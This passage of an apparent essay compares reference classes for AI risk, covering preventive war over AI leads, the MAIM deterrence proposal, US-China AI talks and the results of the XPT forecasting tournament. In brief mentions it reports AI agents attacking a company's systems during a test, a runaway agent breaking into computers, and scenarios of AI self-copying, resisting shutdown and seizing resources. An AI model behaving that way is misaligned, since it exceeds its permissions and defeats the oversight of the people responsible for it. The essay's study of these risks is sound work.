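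Clare puts the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10 percent this century, and of one that causes extinction at about 1 percent. By his figures, roughly one great-power war in five would be at least as bad as the Second World War. The 74 percent from Allison's list also includes much smaller wars, because he counts any war with at least 1,000 deaths a year.

### Why a lead in AI might tempt a rival to strike first

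None of these wars involved a shift in power as fast as the one some people expect from AI. China took about four decades to become a rival to the United States. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, a country a year behind would be three doublings behind. If AI also did most of the leading country's AI research, the gap could widen further.

A fast shift in power is dangerous because it leaves states less time to adjust. James Fearon and other political scientists explain preventive war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would suffer losses of 15 in a war. Fighting now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either side. But suppose one state will soon have AI that cuts the other's chance of winning to 10 percent. After that, the stronger state would concede at most 10 + 15 = 25 to avoid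 a war. It could promise now to concede more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise later. The weaker state therefore does better by attacking now.

In this example, attacking is better than waiting if

loss of power from waiting > combined cost of war

The loss here is 40, which exceeds the combined cost of 30. If the same loss came in eight steps of 5, no single step would be worth a war, and the two states could make a new deal after each one. The example also leaves out the possibility that the stronger state could prevent the war by immediately giving up something, such as access to its technology.

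The formula may explain why nuclear weapons have kept the peace so far. If each side expected to lose 100 by fighting a war, no decline in power could make attacking worthwhile. But a state would lose much less by launching a cyberattack on a data centre. A state that would never launch missiles at a nuclear power might still try to sabotage its AI, and the two could end up in a war that neither had planned.

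The risk of war depends on how large a lead the rival expects, which could be quite different from the lead that AI actually gives. AI leads have been short so far, and turning better AI into military power may take years of building weapons and retraining armies, although cyberattacks need much less of this. Chan worries that calling power transitions dangerous makes leaders treat them as dangerous. The same could happen if governments come to believe that whoever builds AGI first will control the world.

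Past attacks on nuclear programmes may be the closest precedent for this kind of preventive strike. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States didn't attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, when only America had the bomb, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's but decided against it. States have made such attacks on much weaker countries, but the United States let the two great powers whose programmes worried it most finish their bombs. The Soviet and Chinese cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that expecting a rival to gain a terrible weapon isn't enough to make a great power strike.

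### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It predicts that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack power plants or data centres. Because every state knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

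Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states already have the means and motive to threaten each other's AI projects, and that governments should make the resulting standoff stable. They deny they are calling for attacks.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes deterrence as promising, particularly if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. But it argues that deterrence would probably slow AI down without stopping it for good, and that threatening sabotage risks military escalation. It especially emphasizes the danger if companies learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, because a missile strike would then be the only remaining threat and the standoff would be much more dangerous.

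More fundamentally, the long nuclear peace is weak evidence that MAIM would be stable. Under mutual assured destruction, each side in the Cold War threatened to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. MAIM requires a state to act while its rival is still developing its AI, and a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one serving a chatbot. A government could attack too early because it overestimated its rival, or fail to notice a real breakthrough. There is also no Cold War record of states accepting repeated sabotage of their most important projects.

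### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new dialogue in September 2026. The first exchange in the new dialogue was part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name comes from Donald Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't mean that the talks are only about AI that surpasses people. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports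 that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

It isn't clear what the incident channel will cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests one government might notify the other when an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He sees China as behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up.

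US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious aims in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him saying he expects the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

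An incident channel could prevent a war that started by mistake, for example if one government took a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It does much less to reduce the risk of preventive war, where the threatened state may understand the situation correctly. To reduce that risk, each side would need to know roughly how far ahead the other was and have some reason to trust what it would do with a lead. Exchanging test methods might help a little in judging the size of a lead. The United States has added restrictions on Chinese organisations renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. If these work, they will make it harder for China to overtake the United States, but also give China more reason to fear being left behind.

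## What forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared AI to

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and wrote down their reasons. Nobody gave them a reference class, so their reasons show which comparisons forecasters make on their own. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of the threats or on existential risk in general. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for the two groups to converge on good estimates. Their final estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differed by about a factor of eight.

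### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main reasons for high and low estimates.

Rewarding accuracy is hard when the answer won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The institute therefore offered prizes for persuasive rationales and, for questions about the years after 2030, used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others best scored highest.

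Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The institute's post on the AI risk forecasts reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because someone can predict what others think without being right about the risk. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with each other.

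The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts, with the superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons as a comparison.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
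| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The AI figures come from 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts. The forecasts also leave out much of what worries people about AI, because a future in which AI ran the world and left people alive but powerless would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

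### The difficulty of killing everyone

Participants with low estimates often argued that it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Even if AI killed everyone else, those tribes would keep the population above the tournament's threshold. Another team expected the world's armed forces to attack an AI trying to take over mines and factories. One team thought extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

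Participants with higher estimates replied that AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, use engineered diseases, or kill people as a side effect. One team suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures. Another cited the supply problems during the Covid pandemic as a sign that AI could do great harm just by controlling logistics.

The argument about logistics explains why both groups think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement between them. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. That chance is 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for AI experts. The groups differ much more on the chance of a catastrophe, with a median of 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent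 for AI experts.

The same division gives about 2 percent for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters therefore thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely to happen. This fits the argument that AI, unlike a bomb, could look for survivors.

### Animals in the rationales

The comparison with more capable species usually supports high estimates, but one team used it to argue for a low one. The team argued that people haven't tried to exterminate raccoons because raccoons don't threaten them, and that AI that attacked its human rivals would likewise have no reason to hunt down villagers in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. But humans have driven many species extinct without regarding them as rivals, which weakens the argument.

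Another participant thought AI might see people as ants, which are "a nuisance but are easily dealt with", but expected it to control people rather than destroy them, since they could be useful. That resembles what happened to cattle. None of the rationales the institute quotes includes a rate based on the comparison, whereas Freitas-Groff derived one from the megafauna.

### Past promises and recent progress

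To estimate when dangerous AI might arrive, participants mostly compared it with earlier AI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes teams that pointed to predicted dates for AGI that had passed without it, including Kurzweil's. One team cited driverless cars, where the first 90 percent of the problem took about 10 percent of the work. The same team noted that earlier machine learning methods had brought dramatic gains and then reached their limits.

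On the other side, teams cited the speed of recent progress. One participant listed four new systems, including Google's language model PaLM, and argued that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought it very unlikely that anyone could build them by 2022. The same team mentioned a forecasting contest in which people had underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. Both errors raised the estimate of risk, because they suggested that AI's abilities were growing faster than expected and the means of controlling them more slowly.

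One team traced its disagreement to the period members looked at. Those who expected advanced AI within a decade projected from the past year or two, while the others looked at about 75 years of AI and its many optimistic predictions. Both groups used AI's own history, so the comparison alone couldn't settle which was right.

Failed predictions of doom, which sceptics often cite in public, hardly appear in the quoted rationales. The closest example comes from a team that discounted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, because some members thought he was overconfident and had often been wrong. But their argument was about his predictions of when AGI would arrive.

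The rationales show whether a comparison raised or lowered people's estimates but not by how much. The comparisons also may not explain all of the differences between people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Arguments about raccoons or driverless cars can't explain that pattern, so some people may expect more disasters than others.

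### How much the dates mattered

The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, and the median AI expert expected it in 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. These criteria are less demanding than Davidson's definition of AGI.

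Superforecasters also expected slow growth in the resources behind AI. In Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, their forecasts imply that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34 to 91 percent. Over six years, spending would at most double at the superforecasters' rates but grow 6-fold to 49-fold at Epoch's. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs and algorithms. With their numbers, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2080 for transformative AI, forty years later than her own median.

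A survey after the tournament asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI had arrived by 2070. Their answers make it possible to separate how dangerous they thought AGI would be from when they expected it to arrive. The first row gives the tournament forecasts of only the survey respondents, so it differs slightly from the earlier table.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
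|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming an early date for AGI reduces the gap only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives. Allowing another century as well reduces it to a little over twofold. Superforecasters apparently thought that even AGI would take a long time to become dangerous. The comparison is rough because the survey questions asked about extinction from any cause and didn't define it.

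These figures are too imprecise to support fine distinctions. Participants gave the survey's questions less attention than the tournament's, and some answers contradict each other. The median AI expert put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15 percent in a single year at 15 percent by 2070 but 5 percent by 2100, which can't be right because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

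### What others inferred from the results

Some readers of the results have suggested that participants were influenced by numbers they had already seen. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent, and suspected that experts hadn't wanted to stray far from that number. A participant who had put extinction from AI at 22 percent thought others saw Ord's 10 percent as the most extreme respectable opinion and didn't want to go above it. The institute also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave different examples.

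An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the public's answers changed nearly a millionfold, so even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

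Recruitment may have widened the gap too. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the AI experts in the tournament may have been more worried than AI researchers in general. But this doesn't show they were wrong, because people who think AI is dangerous have good reason to join groups that work on the problem.

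### Why few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. By the end, the spread of superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive had fallen by 38 percent. The AI experts' spread had grown by 35 percent, although only nine of them answered the question.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect anyone to check their forecasts soon. On this account, forecasters can hold on to a favourite comparison more easily because the answer is a long way off.

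Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and would rather have spent the time on when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would surpass people. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Others complained that teammates barely took part or gave absurd answers, such as a forecast that fewer than a hundred more humans would ever live. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

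McCluskey also describes a disagreement that better discussion might not have fixed. Many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Someone who believes that impressive demonstrations always come before a disappointment won't be persuaded by another impressive demonstration. McCluskey did persuade one person with a more specific technical objection, who had doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing him to existing work on the problem.

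### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and only one subject, AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

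Participants looked for cruxes, the questions resolvable by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would close the twenty-point gap between the two groups by an expected value of only about one percentage point. The groups largely agreed about the next few years, so events in those years could do little to show which group was right about the rest of the century.

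They also agreed surprisingly closely about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of this agreement is because the question includes milder outcomes than an existential catastrophe. But the gap also shrank in the tournament survey when people considered a longer period. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could do so much damage within this century.

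The rest of the disagreement seems to come from what each side treated as normal. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would remain safe alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. Each side started from its own reference class and expected the other to give evidence for departing from it.

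### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

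| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. Together, the results probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio much nearer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent, and all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

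Superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts forecast $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove about 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the total was 0.01 million. A general suspicion of technological promises would explain both the superforecasters' smaller errors on climate technology and their larger errors on AI. The same suspicion would have been right about some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and wrong about others.

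Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow trends, which favours these simple methods.

### Whether these errors discredit the long-run forecasts

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Readers therefore can't use these accuracy results to decide whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones.

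The superforecasters' errors on AI are a good reason to distrust their AI timelines, but correcting the timelines alone has a limited effect on their estimate of extinction risk. Their survey answers suggest that if they had been certain AGI would arrive by 2070, they would have put the risk by 2100 at about 1 percent, which is more than four times their actual estimate but still half the AI experts'. Raising it further would require showing that they were also wrong about what AGI would do, which no benchmark tests directly.

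On the other hand, superforecasters may have underestimated AI's progress because they expect most things to change slowly, and the same expectation could have led them to underestimate how quickly AGI would become dangerous. The AI experts aren't obviously more reliable on that point, since the results surprised them too.

Early results also favour people who expect fast progress, regardless of how good their judgement is, because forecasts of slow progress tend to fail first, as one commenter on the institute's post noted. A prediction that AI won't win a mathematics medal before 2030 can be proved wrong in 2025, but one that AI will transform the economy by 2040 can't be proved wrong until then. The next set of questions, due in 2030, includes whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts gave it 9 percent.

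Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything. They probably favored AI for the extra resources because they thought it was neglected, so the choice didn't depend on settling whether the risk was 0.38 or 3 percent.

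### The institute's newer panel

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 339 members from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer new questions roughly every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with AGI defined as AI that is better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

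In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, but by 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than experts. The two comparisons used different people and definitions, so individual superforecasters may not have changed their forecasts. Still, the shift suggests that superforecasters as a group are no longer much more sceptical than experts about when AGI will arrive. The groups could agree on dates and still disagree about extinction, since their 2022 estimates of that risk differed sixfold even when both assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

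## Comparing the results and finding why they differ

Superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament differed about eightfold on the risk of extinction from AI. The reference classes used to estimate extinction differ far more, with the highest average more than a thousand times the lowest. Many of the other figures don't concern extinction. In the table below, the extinction figures and the figure for organisations are Freitas-Groff's weighted averages, and the first two rows are Davidson's 2021 estimates.

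| Class | Question | Estimate | Period | Conditional on AGI? | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technical goals | When AGI arrives | 4% (1.5–9%) | 2021–2036 | No | Goals that fields reached are a fair guide to one they haven't |
| Growth in computing power | When AGI arrives | 15% | 2021–2036 | No | More computing power keeps bringing new chances of success |
| Growth in time horizons | When AGI arrives | One-month horizon in 2027 or 2028 | From early 2026 | No | A month-long horizon in software means AGI |
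| Technologies that underdelivered | How far to discount promises | 45% of forecasts came true, 80% in computing | 1967–2000 | No | AGI resembles the other technologies on the list |
| General-purpose technologies | Economic change | 0.07 to 1.24 points of extra growth a year | About ten years | No | People go on doing most of the work |
| Past changes in the growth rate | Economic change | Output doubles every nine days to four years | After the next change | In effect, since AI would have to replace labour | Two or three past changes are enough to predict another |
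| More capable species | Extinction | 6.7% | Fifty years after superhuman AI appears | Yes | The choice of how many apes or monkeys to average over |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources | 20% | Fifty years after superhuman AI appears | Yes | An organisation's resources don't belong to its members |
| Feared inventions | Extinction | 3.9% | Fifty years after the invention | Yes | The half an extinction that the prior adds |
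| Known hazards | Extinction | 0.005% | Any fifty years | Yes, when applied to AI | AI is no better than an asteroid at finding survivors |
| Failed doomsday claims | Whether to believe a warning | 6% | No fixed period | No | The earlier warnings were comparable and really failed |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear war | 1.1% a year | Any year | No | States and AI systems would show the same restraint |
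| Shifts in power between states | War | 74% | One transition, often decades | No | The list contains the right cases |

When two of these figures seem to conflict, a reader should first check whether they describe the same outcome, period and conditions. Careful reading and a little arithmetic often remove much of the conflict. Disagreements about which cases to count and how to measure time are harder to resolve because they depend on judgement.

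### Different outcomes

The 74 percent for shifts in power and the 0.005 percent for known hazards are compatible because the first is the chance of a war with at least 1,000 deaths a year and the second is the chance that everyone dies.

Mixed outcomes are harder to notice inside a single average. Freitas-Groff's overall figure for extinction includes two classes that have little to do with it:

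- **Product defects** average 2.3 percent, but the entries range from about 1 in 5 billion to the 58.5 percent of car models recalled within fifty years.
- **AI incidents** average 0.07 percent over fifty years, a figure he got by fitting curves to deaths in a database of AI accidents and extending them to 8 billion, although none of the curves passed a test of fit.

He gives both classes little weight and considers them the least informative.

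His average for AI's share of resources, about 16 percent over fifty years, also mixes shares with probabilities. One entry is the share of the economy that companies might automate, while another is a 14 percent average chance that a major invention changes the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. The average therefore can't be read as the share of resources AI will control or as the probability that it will take over.

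### Different periods

Freitas-Groff's average risk of extinction is 1 percent for the first ten years after superhuman AI appears, 3.75 percent for the first fifty, and 5 percent with no time limit. Two people who accept all his assumptions could therefore quote figures that differ fivefold because they chose different periods.

Much of the disagreement about war also comes from measuring risk over different lengths of time. Allison's list gives a 74 percent chance per transition, while counting the years since 1945 gives about 6 percent per decade. If a transition lasts fifty years and the yearly risk stays constant, the post-1945 estimate becomes 26 percent per transition. This shrinks the gap from twelvefold to less than threefold, and the rest comes from the choice of cases.

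### Conditional or overall risk

The 6.7 percent from the species class is the risk if somebody builds superhuman AI. Combined with Davidson's central estimate of 20 percent for AGI by 2100, it gives an overall risk of

0.067 × 0.20 = 0.013, or 1.3 percent

His low and high estimates of the probability of AGI by 2100, 5 and 35 percent, give overall risks of 0.3 and 2.3 percent. For someone nearly certain that AGI will arrive by then, the overall risk stays near 6.7 percent. These people's overall figures differ by a factor of up to twenty, although they all agree about how dangerous AI is.

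The conversion also changes how the species class compares with the tournament. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The unconverted 6.7 percent is about eighteen times as high, but the converted 1.3 percent is about three and a half times as high. Even the smaller ratio slightly overstates the difference, because the 1.3 percent includes extinctions up to fifty years after AGI arrives, and those could happen as late as 2150.

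The product is approximate for two more reasons. Davidson's AGI only has to match people at cognitive tasks, while Freitas-Groff's has to surpass them, so the product is too high if AI that surpasses people takes much longer to build. Multiplying a single risk by a single probability also assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Someone who thinks an early arrival would leave too little time for safety research would need to use a higher risk for the early dates.

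### Which cases are counted

Within the species class, the estimate depends mainly on whether a forecaster looks at humans alone or averages their record over other apes and monkeys. Karnofsky discusses an even more extreme example, in which a sceptic might get a starting estimate simply by counting centuries. He himself puts the chance that this is the "most important century" in one sense or another at 15 to 30 percent.

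| What the sceptic assumes | Chance for a given century |
|---|---|
| Civilisation lasts for billions of years | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Humanity's future is as long as its past | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| A 10% chance that people launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least ten thousand, and none of them uses any information about AI. Karnofsky prefers the last one because human civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes. He accepts that his own estimate still differs from this starting estimate by a factor of about a hundred, which other evidence has to account for.

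His preference is reasonable, but it is based on facts about the present century. A forecaster who narrows a reference class this way is using details of the case at hand, which the outside view was supposed to leave aside. That seems unavoidable, since we can't tell from the record of past centuries which of them are comparable to this one.

### Calendar time or computing time

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 15 percent when he counts growth in computing power instead of years.

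Freitas-Groff makes a similar choice about what happens after superhuman AI arrives. He assumes that invasive mammals have spent 200 years in their new habitats and caused extinctions at a constant rate. AI would therefore do a twentieth of that damage in its first ten years if time is measured in years, but all of it if time is measured in computation, because AI could match the mammals' total computation almost immediately. Governments and corporations also gained their resources quickly when time is measured in computation, so he assumes that AI could take an equal share within ten years.

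The effects of the two choices multiply. If a forecaster uses computing time for both the arrival and the damage, the 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036 combines with the species class's full 8.9 percent to give an overall risk above 1 percent. With calendar time for both, the risk is below 1 in 10,000. But each use of computing time needs its own argument. Extra computing power has clearly helped researchers build better AI, but it is much less clear that an AI system could change the physical world faster in proportion to how much it computes.

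### What pooling does to the numbers

Freitas-Groff averages the five extinction classes in two ways. The arithmetic average for the first fifty years is 3.75 percent, and the geometric average is 0.03 percent. He gives a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how someone combines and interprets the classes.

The hundredfold gap between the averages arises because very low estimates pull the geometric average down much more than the arithmetic one. In an example from the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert puts a risk at 10 percent and another at 1 percent. The arithmetic average is 5.5 percent. The geometric average, which multiplies the odds and takes the square root, is 3.2 percent. If the second expert had said 0.01 percent, the arithmetic average would still be 5 percent, but the geometric average would fall to 0.3 percent.

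Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, less to known hazards, and much less to the other three classes. Weights of about 53 percent for species, 37 percent for hazards and 10 percent for the other three combined come close to reproducing both of his averages. With these weights, species account for more than nine tenths of the arithmetic average, which is therefore roughly half the species estimate. The geometric average depends heavily on whether asteroids and bioterrorism belong in the comparison, because leaving out the hazards would raise it about fifteenfold, to 0.5 percent.

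*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic average, which seems better here. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right model for AI, a 50 percent chance that the risk is 6.7 percent makes the overall risk at least 3.3 percent, however low the estimates from other classes are. Geometric averages make more sense for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, when each forecaster has some of the evidence.

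Geometric averages also require a decision about estimates at or near zero, since a single zero makes the whole average zero. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest value. He must have done something similar with the collapse of the vacuum of space, because using its yearly chance of 10^−660 would have made his average for hazards far lower than the one he reports.

Some of his published figures can't be right:

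- For AI incidents over fifty years, the geometric average is 0.139 percent but the stated maximum is 0.104 percent. The maximum is identical to the one for ten years, so he probably forgot to update it.
- For AI's share of the economy over fifty years, the arithmetic average is 30.5 percent but the stated minimum is 34.3 percent. Every entry he lists is above 50 percent.
- For the same share over ten years, the minimum is higher than the maximum.

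The first error hardly affects his extinction estimate, because AI incidents have so little weight in it. His results for AI's share of resources are less reliable. He reports a pooled average of 16 to 26 percent, and the upper figure is a geometric average over fifty years. The geometric averages are 0.8 percent over ten years and 3.3 percent with no time limit. The fifty-year average should lie between those two, so the 26 percent looks like a mistake.

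### Objections to arguing from reference classes

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes arguments over which class AI belongs to as "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the emergence of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too conservative.

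Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the reference class they chose. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes, even if this only supports vague predictions.

He accepts the outside view for problems such as predicting when a student will finish an essay. If a student has repeatedly planned to finish ten days early but finished only one day early, the next essay will probably go the same way, because there are many past cases and the new one resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. He objects when people cite such results to justify relying on a class with three or four very different members, and then treat further argument as a sign of bias.

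Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, because he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and never tried to end the discussion. He objected that those arguments relied on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" whose usefulness for prediction nobody had established. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to halt debate, but maintained that the post he was criticising was an attempt to do so.

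Yudkowsky has elsewhere proposed a useful test, under which a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. AI would probably fail this test for most of the classes in the table. It differs from apes more than apes differ from each other, and the same is true of asteroids and supervolcanoes. The comparison with past rivalries between states might pass, since a future rivalry over AI would still be between governments.

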